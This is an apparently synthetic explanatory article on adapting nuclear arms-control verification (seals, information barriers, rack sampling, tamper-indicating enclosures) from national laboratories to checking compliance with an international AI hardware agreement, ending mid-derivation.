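# National laboratories' arms-control verification expertise and its application to AI hardware

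## What the laboratories do and what an AI agreement would need checked

Arms-control verification means checking whether a state keeps its promises about its weapons. In the nuclear field, it relies on seals, cameras, radiation detectors and agreed procedures for using them. Much of this equipment comes from the government laboratories that design and maintain warheads, because only someone who knows a warhead's design can judge how much a given measurement would reveal about it.

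In the 2020s, researchers began to ask whether these methods could also check compliance with an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), under which states would accept rules on how they train or use their most powerful systems. No such agreement exists yet. These systems run on AI accelerators, chips specialised for training and running AI models, which developers install by the thousand in data centres. Proposals for checking compliance focus on the hardware, and the weapons laboratories have long experience inspecting a rival's hardware.

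### The laboratories

In the United States the work falls mainly to laboratories of the Department of Energy. Sandia, in New Mexico, engineers the non-nuclear parts of American warheads. Its verification work covers seals, monitoring equipment and how to get two rival states to trust the same electronics. Los Alamos, also in New Mexico, designs warheads and specialises in measuring plutonium and uranium through the wall of a closed container. Lawrence Livermore in California, the other design laboratory, works on detecting and measuring nuclear tests. Pacific Northwest, in Washington State, builds sensitive radiation detectors, including some that detect the traces a nuclear test leaves in the air. Oak Ridge in Tennessee contributes methods for measuring enriched uranium. Savannah River in South Carolina developed beside a plant that made plutonium and tritium for weapons, and contributes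 experience of handling such materials on an industrial scale.

Britain's counterpart is the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE). It has worked with Sandia on ways to check programmable chips inside inspection equipment, according to the references in Brotz (2019), *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*. The CEA, France's atomic energy commission, designs French warheads and analyses seismic data for signs of nuclear tests. VNIIEF, the Russian weapons institute at Sarov, worked with American laboratories on AVNG, a radiation-measuring system. The China Academy of Engineering Physics designs China's warheads, and its scientists have published research on verification, although China has never accepted a treaty limit on the number of its warheads.

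### Safeguards and arms control

*Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay by Panda with James McKeon (2026), distinguishes two kinds of nuclear verification that writers on AI tend to treat as one.

Safeguards are the checks that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) makes inside a state to confirm that civilian nuclear material stays civilian. The state declares where its uranium and plutonium are, and inspectors check the declaration by counting and weighing containers and taking samples. They leave seals and cameras behind so that they don't have to recount everything on the next visit. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), the agency aims for a 90% chance of detecting the diversion of the most sensitive material from a declared plant, and it had about $150 million for verification in 2022. For a long time, safeguards were weak at detecting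 undeclared plants. Iraq came close to a weapon in the early 1990s through secret facilities, and governments responded with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that lets inspectors look well beyond the declared sites.

Arms-control verification proper takes place between states. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, told each other how many missiles, bombers and deployed warheads they had, then checked those declarations with satellites and visiting inspectors. The inspectors mostly used simple methods such as using tape measures and checking serial numbers. Each side also posted resident monitors outside a few missile factories to check anything leaving that was large enough to hold a banned missile. The last of these treaties, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (Rakotoarimanga, 2026) counts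 it as the final binding transparency framework for American and Russian strategic forces. The laboratories therefore currently have no Russian–American treaty to which they can apply their arms-control skills.

Safeguards and arms control differ in secrecy and in who builds the instruments, and both differences matter for AI. An inspector can usually see the full radiation reading from a drum of nuclear waste because it reveals nothing secret, but the same reading from a warhead could reveal its design. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in the Los Alamos paper *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, note that in most IAEA inspections the inspecting side designs the equipment and the inspected state gets a chance to vet it. For some warhead measurement systems, the warhead's owner has built the equipment and the inspecting side has had an often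 very limited chance to examine it.

Panda and McKeon observe that writers on AI usually apply the safeguards model to computing inside a state. That model only partly fits an AI data centre. Like a power reactor, a data centre is a civilian, commercial plant, but the AI model files inside it are among its owner's most valuable secrets, and a state that used them for intelligence or military work would guard them much as it guards a warhead design. An AI agreement would probably need inspections as routine as the IAEA's, with secrecy closer to that of a warhead measurement. No existing regime has had to combine the two on this scale.

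### Host and inspector

The host is the party whose facility or equipment is inspected, and the inspector is the party that checks it. Brotz calls the inspector the "monitor", and computer scientists tend to call the host the "prover" and the inspector the "verifier". When two nuclear powers inspect each other, each is host and inspector in turn. This gives a host some reason to cooperate, since it will soon want the same access for its own inspectors.

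Both sides have to trust the measuring equipment, for different reasons. Certification is the host's check that the equipment is safe to use in its facility and leaks no secrets. Authentication is the inspector's check that the equipment is genuine, unaltered and gives true readings. Tolk (2015), in *Authentication in Arms Control*, extends authentication to the data, so the inspector also needs to know that a reading came from this instrument, in the agreed time window, and that nobody changed it afterwards.

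An information barrier is hardware and procedures that take in a secret measurement and release only an agreed answer. A simple one is a radiation detector in a closed steel box with one lamp on the outside. The host places a warhead in front of it, and the lamp turns green if the detector finds more than an agreed mass of plutonium. Nothing else leaves the box. The host can certify the box with little worry, but the inspector sees only a green lamp and cannot tell whether the wire behind it leads to the detector or to a battery. MacArthur and colleagues describe this problem, in which a barrier that is very good at protecting the host's information is equally good at keeping evidence from the inspector. If the inspector brings a spectrometer from home instead, the inspector can authenticate it, but the host cannot let it near the warhead.

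Each side would like to be the last to examine the equipment in private, but only one can be. Under the Los Alamos proposal, the two sides therefore design the instrument together and the host certifies several identical units. The inspector randomly picks one for the inspection and at least one more to take home and pull apart, and the spares go into storage under joint seal. Suppose there are ten units, the host has secretly altered five, and a teardown always finds an alteration. If the inspector tears down one unit, the host gets away with it about 28% of the time, because the inspector has to choose an altered unit for use and a clean one for study. With four teardowns, the host's best strategy is to alter only two units, which succeeds about 11% of the time. The method uses up hardware, and it fails if either side loses track of a unit between selection and use. MacArthur and colleagues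 concede that the practicalities of random selection are not well understood.

American specialists have worked on this since at least 1999. In *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment*, Tolk and Benz (2018) recall two groups that the Energy and Defense departments jointly funded, an Information Barrier Working Group of January 1999 and an Authentication Task Force of September 2000. Tolk and Benz still call satisfying both sides at once a challenge.

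### What inspectors would have to establish

An AI agreement could contain many different rules, such as regular tests of powerful models for dangerous capabilities, a halt to the development of a model whose risks nobody can manage, or restrictions on models specialised for military purposes (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025). Whatever the rule, inspectors would have much the same tasks: count and locate a state's AI accelerators, confirm that nobody has swapped or altered them, and check what they compute.

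Baker and colleagues put this into a logical scheme which starts, as safeguards do, from declarations. The host declares its large clusters of accelerators and what it runs on them. The inspector then has four claims to verify:

- The declared computations took place as the host described them.
- The models, data and code in those computations meet the rules.
- The known clusters did no other large-scale work on the side.
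- There are no large clusters that the host has failed to declare.

If all four claims hold, no large violation is possible, where "large" means thousands of high-end chips working for several months. The scheme therefore does not affect small users, but it may also miss small, dangerous uses. Counting, locating and tracking chips mostly helps check the fourth claim, since the first three concern what the chips compute.

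A state that wants to cheat will choose the claim on which it is least likely to be caught. A regime with a 90% chance of detecting a false statement on each of three claims and a 30% chance on the fourth therefore has, in practice, a 30% chance of catching a determined violator. Baker and colleagues add that a violator could also spread a violation over several claims and keep each piece small.

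They then propose six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four claims by itself.

| Layer | How it works | Hardware the inspector must trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The accelerator runs only approved system software and signs records of its own work | The accelerator itself | Researchers have repeatedly broken such features, and flaws in the silicon are usually permanent |
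| Network taps | Separate devices log a sample of the data that chips exchange | The taps, and the computers that analyse the logs | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip; encrypted traffic is useless without the key |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use, temperature or electromagnetic emissions, while separate computers re-run samples of the declared work | The sensors, and a trusted cluster for the re-runs | Imprecise, so small violations disappear in the margin of error |
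| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations through a protected channel | None | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | None | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | States spy, as they already do | None that the host has agreed to | Third countries find the results hard to check |

Chip features, taps and sensors depend on physical hardware, where a weapons laboratory's expertise is useful. A tap needs a housing that shows whether anyone has opened it, and the host needs assurance that the tap is not a spying device. Baker and colleagues suggest shared open designs, scanning the devices and taking apart a random sample, methods similar to those in the Los Alamos paper. To rule out undeclared clusters, they suggest that inspectors follow random samples of accelerators from the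 factory to destruction, using inspections, perhaps cameras, and identifiers that are hard to counterfeit. In arms control this is called chain of custody, an unbroken record showing that nobody has altered or swapped an item.

The personnel layers need little new technology and could start soonest, but they are mostly outside the laboratories' expertise. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which was released in 2023, credited 287 contributors, not counting the Microsoft staff involved, and each was a possible whistleblower. These layers may weaken over time because automated development would need fewer people.

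None of the hardware layers is ready. Baker and colleagues expect them to remain open to circumvention until much more research is done, and cite a count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel and AMD security technologies of this kind. Replacing insecure accelerators would be slow and expensive; they estimate $120 billion for four million chips at $30,000 each. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort, given special-purpose verification hardware and a data centre that both sides have checked.

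Uppsala University (2026) has published a proposal for a new inspection body that would begin by remotely monitoring power grids, chip exports and cloud services. It would send people on site when something looked anomalous, when a member state asked, and for routine visits to the largest facilities. Anomalies would trigger inspections automatically, because states have historically been reluctant to accuse a violator with a powerful patron. Remote monitoring could help to find a data centre, but it would provide much less information about the work going on inside.

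### The missing signature

According to Baker, the IAEA focuses on uranium and plutonium partly because they are rare and emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. The nuclear field has its own dual-use problem, since the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can be rearranged to make material for a bomb. But weapon-grade uranium differs measurably from reactor fuel, so an inspector who wipes a cloth over a surface may pick up particles that the host cannot explain.

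An AI accelerator offers nothing like this. The same chip in the same rack can train a permitted model one day and a forbidden one the next, and an inspector who later examined the chip would find no physical trace of either. The two jobs differ in their code and data, which the host can encrypt, delete or move to another country. Harack and colleagues see making credible claims about the rules that govern a computation as the central difficulty of the subject. Baker and colleagues describe a "large leap" from locating a data centre to determining its use.

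Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) reports the counterargument that computing leaves a measurable footprint, which states could track much as they track nuclear material. This is correct about the quantity of computation. Thousands of accelerators draw a great deal of power, so a rule that capped total computation could rely on power readings. These readings may even distinguish training a model from answering users' queries. But Baker and colleagues judge them too coarse to settle any of the four claims in full, and a rule about which model a company trains, or on what data, needs much finer evidence.

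The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, objects more broadly that it is a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose capability and the real contest is over inputs such as computing power, chip factories and talent (NIPP 2026). This is a good argument against expecting AI treaties to resemble missile treaties, but a weaker one against inspecting hardware, since computing power and chip factories are physical things that inspectors can visit.

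Much of nuclear arms verification never depended on radiation. Treaty inspectors identified missiles by size, serial number and location, and an accelerator has all three. But there are far more accelerators to track. New START capped each side at 700 deployed missiles and bombers, while the chip designer Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre processors in 2023 alone, according to one estimate that Baker and colleagues cite. Random sampling helps inspectors handle the larger numbers, but a method that works for a missile in a silo may be useless for an accelerator, which fits in a suitcase.

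The laboratories have also faced the problem of a missing signature in their own instruments. Brotz points out that an inspector can check simple equipment by eye or by X-ray, but a programmable chip looks the same whatever software it runs. He proposes agreeing in writing on everything the device may do, then testing each stage of design and manufacture against the previous one to confirm that it has all the agreed functions and no others. If a trusted copy of the software exists, the inspector can compare the two bit for bit. Without one, the inspector has to compare functions, which leaves room for doubt, and many of the tools for doing so did not exist in 2019.

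That remedy suits a small instrument whose two users want it to be simple and open. A commercial accelerator is enormously complex, its design is proprietary, and its owner changes the software constantly. Baker was fairly hopeful in 2023 that preparation would reduce the main foreseeable obstacles to AI verification to a size that nuclear arms control had managed before. But he was assuming that verification mechanisms would be built into the chips, and he and his colleagues later found the most severe unsolved problems in chip security. It is therefore still unknown how much of each seal, enclosure, barrier and custody procedure that the laboratories have built would work when the object under inspection gives off no sign of what it is doing.

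## Seals used by nuclear inspectors, and seals on AI servers

IAEA inspectors use seals more often than any other device. An inspector who has counted the contents of a container closes it, loops a wire through the closure and joins the ends of the wire in a small numbered seal. The seal gives no physical protection, since anyone can cut the wire, but the inspector will find out on the next visit.

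The 2011 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* treats the seal as one part of a system that also includes the container and the wire joining the two. Inspectors have to examine the whole system, because someone could get in through a hole in the container and leave the seal intact. For the same reason, some equipment sits in a housing that shows damage anywhere on its surface.

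### The metal cap seal and its successor

Since the 1960s the agency's standard seal has been a copper and brass disc about the size of a coin, with a base and a cap that snaps onto it. Inspectors use it as follows:

1. Before the seal leaves the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna, staff scratch the inside and melt solder onto it. The marks are random, so no two seals match. Staff photograph them and file the picture under the seal's number.
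2. At the plant, the inspector threads a stranded wire around the closure and through the base, then snaps on the cap.
3. On a later visit, the inspector checks the container and the wire for damage, cuts the wire and fits a new seal.
4. The old seal travels back to Vienna, where staff open it, compare the marks with the photograph and look for signs of tampering.

A seal's materials cost about a dollar, but the labour costs far more. Heidi Smartt of Sandia told Nuclear Engineering International that examining the returned seals occupies about two IAEA staff and that their search for anything odd in a seal's look and feel is fairly subjective. If somebody opens a container, the agency may not find out until the inspector is back in Vienna.

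*The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021), written by IAEA staff, describes how the agency worked to replace a seal design that was then more than 50 years old. The agency mainly wanted a seal that inspectors could check on the spot. It presented the result, the field verifiable passive seal, in 2022. According to the IAEA's *New Seals to Verify the Use of Nuclear Material and Technology Demonstrated*, the seal is made of aluminium and polycarbonate parts with unique patterns etched into them, and it needs no tools, battery or upkeep. When inspectors attach a seal, they use a handheld reader with its own lens and light to take three reference photographs. On the next visit, they photograph the seal again and compare the images on site. The reader also records who attached the seal, where and when, which the agency used to track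 by hand. The IAEA planned to expand the seal's use from 2023 and eventually retire the metal cap seal.

Sandia and Oak Ridge designed a rival seal from the same list of about 40 requirements, although the IAEA is not a customer. Their puck-shaped seal contains L-DOPA, a chemical that reacts with oxygen to make melanin, a brown pigment. Any damage lets in air, and a permanent dark stain spreads from the damaged spot. The stain starts to show within about an hour and is obvious within a day. A random swirl of coloured beads identifies each seal. An inspector can spot the stain by eye, which would help where the host bans cameras.

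### Fibre-optic and electronic seals

The COBRA seal uses a loop of many thin plastic optical fibres instead of a wire. Closing the seal body cuts some of the fibres at random. When the inspector shines a light into the loop, the uncut fibres form a pattern of bright points, which a camera records at installation and at each check. If the pattern has changed, somebody has disturbed the loop or swapped the seal. The current version also has reflective metal particles moulded into its body in a random arrangement. The original was designed for the IAEA, and *Laboratory/Field Evaluation of Modified Cobra Seal System* (Drayer and Ystesund, 1989) describes an update that Sandia developed after users suggested improvements. One COBRA seal costs about $100. The IAEA reported in 2016 that it deployed about 2,000 a year, typically alongside metal cap seals for extra reliability.

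The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has a seal for spent fuel stored under water, in the form of a bolt that replaces an ordinary one in the container's lid. The seal contains a random stack of metal discs and a part that breaks when someone removes the bolt. The inspector reads both with ultrasound, and can still identify the bolt after the part has broken.

All these seals can show that somebody opened a closure, but electronic seals can also show when and how often. *VACOSS 3, A versatile and Tamper-Resistant Electronic Sealing System* (Bueker and Arning, 1981) describes an electronic seal that the German company ProCom and the Jülich nuclear research centre developed under an IAEA contract. The seal monitored a fibre-optic loop, stored up to ten openings and closings in encrypted form, and was reusable.

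Its successor is the electronic optical sealing system (EOSS), which Germany's support programme for the IAEA developed with the participation of Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. EOSS sends a pulse of light through its loop about eight times a second and records the date, time and duration of every opening. The IAEA knows of no way to splice the fibre between two pulses. The loop can be more than a kilometre long, up to 32 seals can share one connection, and inspectors can read them remotely. If anyone breaks into the electronics, the seal erases its encryption keys.

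Such a seal costs a few thousand dollars and needs new batteries every two years. Before the IAEA would authorise it, it had to pass tests for heat, humidity, vibration, shock, drops and electromagnetic interference (Richter, Rosenstock and colleagues, 2004). Electronics also age, and the manufacturer of the older seal stopped supporting it. Smartt, Brotz and colleagues have since examined how well EOSS will last through the operation, shutdown and dismantling of German reactors. An AI data centre replaces its hardware every few years, so long service life would matter less there.

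The reflective particle tag, also from Sandia, mainly identifies an object rather than sealing it. Sandia designed the tag for weapons that the START missile treaty would limit, and American officials demonstrated it to the Soviet delegation in 1989. The inspector applies a clear adhesive containing thousands of tiny reflective particles of hematite, an iron oxide. A reader clamps onto a frame around the tag, lights it from four angles and photographs the reflections. A forger would have to reproduce the position and tilt of every particle. The tag needs no power and withstands extreme temperatures and rough handling. It also works as a seal if the inspector applies it across a container's seam. Because a clamped reader doesn't fit everywhere, Sandia has worked on a handheld one that reads the tag without touching it.

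### How many seals the IAEA checks

In 2016 the IAEA had more than 23,000 seals installed at nuclear facilities, along with over 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors. More recent figures count the seals it verifies each year, which numbered 27,900 in 2021, 25,600 in 2022 and 26,000 in 2023. Passive seals, which have no electronics, accounted for more than 17,000 of the 2021 total, according to the IAEA's *Small device, big effect*. In 2023 IAEA staff spent 14,302 days on site carrying out 3,136 field verifications, an average of about eight seals per verification.

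In 2024 the IAEA visited more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, so the average site has perhaps 20 seals to check in a year. A single AI data centre would have far more closures to seal.

### How far to trust a seal

The harder a seal is to open and close again without leaving a trace, the stronger the evidence it provides when found intact. Ordinary product testing doesn't measure that difficulty. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested four devices for use at a storage site for Russian weapons material at Mayak: the COBRA seal, the metal cap seal, a mechanical seal and a commercial tamper tape. It exposed them to the conditions they might meet there. It also tried four alternatives to the tape after receiving new test data from the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

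In parallel, Los Alamos carried out a vulnerability assessment, in which specialists try to defeat a device as a cheating host would. PNNL left the results out of its report. Detailed findings would help anyone planning to cheat, which is a good reason to keep them private, but outsiders then have to trust whoever ran the test. Two rival states are unlikely to trust each other's tests, so each would want its own specialists to attack the design of a seal for AI hardware before agreeing to it.

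The IAEA deals with the problem partly by having an independent body assess every sealing system it authorises, as Sandia did for EOSS in the late 1990s. Software that guides inspectors through installation and checking makes the outcome depend less on their training and judgement. Combining seals, as with the COBRA and metal cap seals, also helps because a cheat then has to defeat two unrelated mechanisms, and cameras add a third. But the longer a design stays in service, the more time an adversary has to exploit any weakness in it, which was one of the arguments for replacing the metal cap seal.

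### Where seals would go in a data centre

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors count the accelerators in a data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave. They think this could be done immediately if inspectors had access. Seals would complement the cameras, which can't see inside a closed rack.

In a large AI data centre, the obvious place for a seal is the door of each cabinet that holds accelerators. Some cabinet designs hold 72. If the cabinet walls are sound, intact seals on every door show that nobody has removed, added or swapped an accelerator since the last visit. They provide no evidence about what the accelerators computed, because operators can load new models and code over the network without opening the doors.

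Seals on network ports bear a little more directly on how the chips are used. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but only a very slow link to the outside, which is enough for answering users' queries but not for the constant exchange of data that training across many groups requires. Inspectors could check the wiring once, then seal the cables in place and put sealed plugs in the unused ports. A broken seal would show that someone might have rewired the group. Seals can't measure traffic on the permitted cable, so the slow link would have to be physically incapable of going faster, or the inspector would need a meter on it.

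The spare-part store most resembles a nuclear store because it is a closed room with a known number of items, and people don't enter it all the time. It also deserves attention because a boxed accelerator on a shelf is easier to take away than one bolted into a running rack. Sealed cages would work here much as they do for drums of uranium, and the inspector would recount the contents of only the cages that somebody had opened.

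Seals provide the strongest evidence on machines that an agreement requires the host to switch off. If the inspector disconnects a rack, checks that it has no other source of power and seals the power inlet, an intact seal shows that the rack has computed nothing since. This is the only case in which a seal directly shows what the accelerators were doing. A temporary halt to training would therefore be much easier to verify with seals than a rule about what kind of training is allowed, provided that the racks are unplugged for the halt.

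The host may worry that a seal could be used to spy on it. A metal or plastic seal can't be, because it contains no electronics. An electronic seal with a data connection is a foreign computer inside the building, and the host would have to certify it. Even the reader for the IAEA's new passive seal is a camera with software, which a company might not want near its servers. A seal that visibly stains when damaged avoids this problem, but it doesn't record when the damage happened.

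The cost of the seals is unlikely to be an obstacle. A data centre with 100,000 accelerators in racks of 72 has about 1,389 racks. Sealing the front and back doors of each would take about 2,800 seals. At $3,000 each, electronic seals would cost about $8.3 million, while the accelerators would cost $3 billion at the $30,000 apiece that Baker and colleagues assume. The number of seals is a bigger problem. Nvidia is thought to have shipped nearly four million data-centre processors in 2023. If they all sat in such racks, the doors would need about 111,000 seals, more than four times as many as the IAEA verified worldwide that year.

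### Maintenance

Most nuclear containers stay shut for months or years, but technicians have to open server racks to repair equipment that breaks down. If one accelerator in 50 needs replacing each year, technicians in a data centre with 100,000 of them would break the seals on five or six racks every day, not counting repairs to cables, power supplies and cooling. A host that wanted to open a rack for another reason could falsely report a fault.

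Sweden plans to build a repository for spent nuclear fuel. Operators will seal transport casks at one plant, then check and remove the seals at the repository, about once a day for several decades. The Sandia paper *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* describes having IAEA inspectors handle every seal as an onerous burden. The IAEA currently lets an operator apply a seal or remove it, but not both. An operator that did both would be vouching for itself. The paper's aim is therefore to find seals reliable enough for operators to apply, check and remove themselves.

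Data-centre operators would need the same freedom, and electronic seals come closest to providing it. The technician opens the rack, replaces the part and closes the loop, while the seal records the time and duration. The inspector later compares the seal's log with the repair records and the camera footage. An opening without a repair record is suspicious, and so is a three-hour opening for a repair that should take ten minutes. Running one loop through a whole row of racks would save money, but the inspector could not tell from the log which door had been opened.

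Another option is to make technicians wait for an inspector. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips. If inspectors were nearby, the operator could leave failed machines switched off and repair them all in one supervised session a week. With five or six failures a day and an average wait of three and a half days, about 19 repairs would be pending at any time. Even if each failure put a whole rack out of action, this would idle only about 1.4% of the accelerators. A company would complain about the lost capacity, but the loss is modest given that an inspector would be present at every opening.

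Neither arrangement shows what a technician did inside the rack. To establish that, the inspector needs to know that the installed part came from the sealed store and that the removed part went back there. Tags on individual parts, like those used to track items in transit, would help.

### How many racks to check

An inspector doesn't have to examine every seal. Suppose that a data centre has *N* sealed racks, that the host has secretly opened *r* of them, and that the inspector picks *n* at random. Any one opened rack escapes the sample with probability 1 − *n*/*N*. All *r* escape with a probability of about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*r*. If the inspector is willing to accept a probability *b* of missing them all, setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives

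*n* ≈ *N*(1 − *b*^(1/*r*))

For the data centre with 1,389 racks, let *r* be 14, about 1% of the total, and let *b* be 0.05. The fourteenth root of 0.05 is about 0.807, so the inspector has to check about 19.3% of the racks, or 268. The exact calculation, which accounts for the inspector never picking the same rack twice, gives a miss probability of 4.9%, so the approximation is good enough.

The result depends heavily on how small a violation the inspector wants to catch.

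| Racks opened | Accelerators in them | Racks to check for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 1,320 |
| 5 | 360 | 626 |
| 14 | 1,008 | 268 |
| 50 | 3,600 | 81 |

Baker and colleagues are concerned with violations involving thousands of high-end chips, for which a sample of about a hundred racks would be enough. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues is much stricter, banning any concentration of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s (high-end Nvidia accelerators) outside monitored facilities. A single rack could exceed that limit, and an inspector must check 95% of the racks to have a 95% chance of finding one that has been opened. Random sampling would then save almost no inspection work, which makes seals that report tampering automatically much more attractive.

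Sampling works well for very large sites if the inspector is looking for a fixed share of opened racks. If 1% of the racks have been opened, a site with ten times as many racks needs a sample of about 296 instead of 268.

The formula rests on several assumptions, some of which are doubtful in a data centre:

- The host doesn't know which racks the inspector will pick, and cannot repair or replace a seal after finding out.
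- A check always reveals an opened seal. If it does so only half the time, the sample has to double, to about 535 racks.
- Intact seals never look broken. If 1% of them do, a sample of 268 produces two or three false alarms per visit, each of which somebody has to investigate.
- Every opened rack is a violation. Repairs break this assumption daily, so the inspector first has to set aside the openings that the records explain, and a host could hide a violation among them.
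- The list of racks is complete. Sampling 268 racks out of 1,389 reveals nothing about a rack in another building that the host never declared.

Checking the seals with a handheld reader looks manageable. At five minutes per rack, one inspector would need about three working days to check 268 racks. With metal cap seals on both doors of each rack, the inspector would instead have to take 536 seals back for examination and wait for the results.

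### The list that sampling needs

Someone has to compile the list of racks before an inspector can draw a sample from it. The nuclear version is the physical inventory listing, an itemised account of the nuclear material at a facility, with its type, quantity, form and exact location. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, presented at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), Krawec (2026) considers what the AI equivalent would be. Krawec takes 24 tools the IAEA uses to evaluate states, looks for a counterpart to each in AI development or computing hardware, and judges them on how complex they would be to build, whether they need several states to cooperate, who would be willing to adopt them, and how soon they could start.

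Krawec discusses three of the tools in detail. She rates a public database of open-source information about AI as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. The IAEA's own database automatically collects news, papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard each entry. She rates the feasibility of voluntary reporting by AI companies as medium. Companies already publish documents on their models' capabilities and risks, but they would have to agree to disclose more. She rates the feasibility of the hardware inventory, a confidential list of every chip, server, storage unit and network device in a data centre, as low, because it requires a central body with the power to demand it.

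These are one researcher's judgements, and they give heavy weight to what could happen within about a year. The low rating also reflects the missing institution rather than any difficulty in listing servers, which data-centre operators presumably already do for their own accounts. Sealing racks would face the same obstacle, since inspectors need the right to enter a building before they can attach seals. But two states could grant each other that right by treaty without a world agency, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for missiles, so Krawec's rating is probably too pessimistic for a bilateral agreement.

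## Tamper-indicating enclosures around equipment and AI accelerators

An intact seal on a rack's door does not show whether someone has drilled through a side panel, then plugged the hole, sanded it and painted over it. *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey* (Smartt and Gastelum, 2015) describes housings designed to show such damage. Researchers have studied these enclosures less than seals, although inspectors need both.

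An enclosure can be as small as the body of a seal or as large as a room. Inspectors can build their own cabinets from any material, but a host may refuse to let anyone coat or modify its containers. The host owns nearly everything in an AI data centre, so methods that work on an ordinary metal box have an advantage there.

### Surfaces that show damage

The IAEA houses much of its monitoring equipment in anodised aluminium. Anodising coats the metal in an oxide with a different texture, so a cut shows as bare metal. The agency's cabinets also have a powder-coat finish that is hard to repair invisibly. Another option is to shrink-wrap the item in several layers of film with different printed patterns, which the inspector compares with a photograph on the next visit.

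These surfaces need no power, but an inspector has to examine all of them, including the back and underside, which may be out of reach. Ordinary handling leaves scratches, and the inspector has to judge whether each one is a sign of tampering.

Sandia has tried to make damage impossible to overlook by using L-DOPA, a chemical that darkens in air and is also used in its puck-shaped seal. Smartt, Corbin and Livesay (2020), in *Visually Obvious Tamper-Indicating Enclosure based on O2-Sensitivity*, put bubbles of L-DOPA solution into silicone, which oxygen passes through easily, and encased the silicone in epoxy, which keeps most oxygen out. They then drilled through the epoxy and photographed the sample for 22 hours. The bubbles turned from pale yellow to dark brown. Because oxygen keeps spreading through the silicone, a single hole can eventually discolour the whole enclosure.

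Heat is the main suspected cause of false alarms. Warm epoxy may let in enough oxygen to darken an undamaged sample, and Sandia planned to test this by cycling samples through heat and humidity. It also still had to test how the material ages and withstands corrosion and radiation.

Sandia's final report on the project, *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures with Visually Obvious Tamper Response*, describes a second version, a paint containing microcapsules that change colour when ruptured. It could go on existing cases, walls or even circuit boards. By 2024 the team had made entire enclosures from the colour-changing material, according to Sandia Lab News (2024), but it was still considering whether to seek federal money for field tests of its devices.

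### Comparing a wall with its earlier record

Inspectors can also check the walls of an ordinary metal container for hidden repairs. A coil carrying alternating current induces eddy currents in nearby metal, and these change the coil's impedance. The size of the change depends on the metal's conductivity and magnetic permeability, which drilling, plugging and welding all alter. An inspector scans the container, keeps the record and compares it with a later scan.

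*Eddy-Current Testing of Welded Stainless Steel Storage Containers*, a 1999 Sandia study by Tolk and Stoker, describes an attempt to hide four holes from eddy-current testing. Tolk and Stoker drilled two 1 mm and two 2 mm holes in a stainless steel plate 1 cm thick, then pressed in plugs cut from the same piece of steel. They plated one plug of each size with gold so that the joint would conduct more like solid metal, and ground the surface until the plugs were extremely difficult to see or feel. The scan showed all four, although the gold weakened the signal considerably.

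The same equipment could tell containers apart by their welds. Two scans of one container's bottom weld were nearly identical, while another container's weld produced a very different curve. If a host cut a container open and welded it shut again, the new weld would therefore not match an earlier scan.

These were small laboratory tests. The method can detect only differences larger than the variation between two scans of an undamaged wall. That variation depends on how precisely the machine positions the probe and how stable its electronics are. If either drifts, an untouched container could look altered. Tolk and Stoker had not yet tested long-term stability.

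Flash thermography is faster than eddy-current scanning. A lamp briefly heats the surface and an infrared camera records how it cools. A plug or a hollow impedes the flow of heat into the wall and shows up as a patch that cools differently. In *Active Thermal Standoff Inspection for Physical Authentication*, Merkle, Cates and colleagues (2010) used it on a steel instrument case with plugged holes of 1/16, 1/8 and 3/16 of an inch. It found all but the smallest hole, which was about 1.6 mm across and wide enough for a thin wire. Data collection took seconds, whereas an eddy-current scan of the case took about 20 minutes and needed a custom fixture.

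Depth also limits the method. In an aluminium panel half an inch thick, it reliably found hidden holes only if they were wider than their depth below the surface. It did better on building materials, finding every 7-inch opening that the team had cut in wall tiles and cosmetically repaired. The team first had to coat the metal samples with washable black paint, which a data-centre operator may object to.

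Time would be a constraint in a data centre. A site with 100,000 accelerators, eight to a server, has 12,500 servers. By the sampling formula for seals, an inspector must scan 296 servers to have a 95% chance of catching a host that has opened 1% of them. At 20 minutes each, eddy-current scans would take about 99 hours. Either method would also require technicians to pull each server out of its rack, since the camera or probe has to reach every side.

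### Meshes, fibres and sensors

Oak Ridge's approach is to wrap the container in electrically conductive fabric and measure the resistance between electrodes spread across it. *Development of a Whole Container Seal* (2014) models the fabric as a nearly infinite square grid of identical resistors. The model shows why a cut is detectable:

1. Let each resistor have resistance *R*. Feed a current *I* into one junction. By symmetry, a quarter of it leaves through each of the four resistors that meet there.
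2. Draw the same current out at a neighbouring junction. Again by symmetry, a quarter of it arrives through each resistor.
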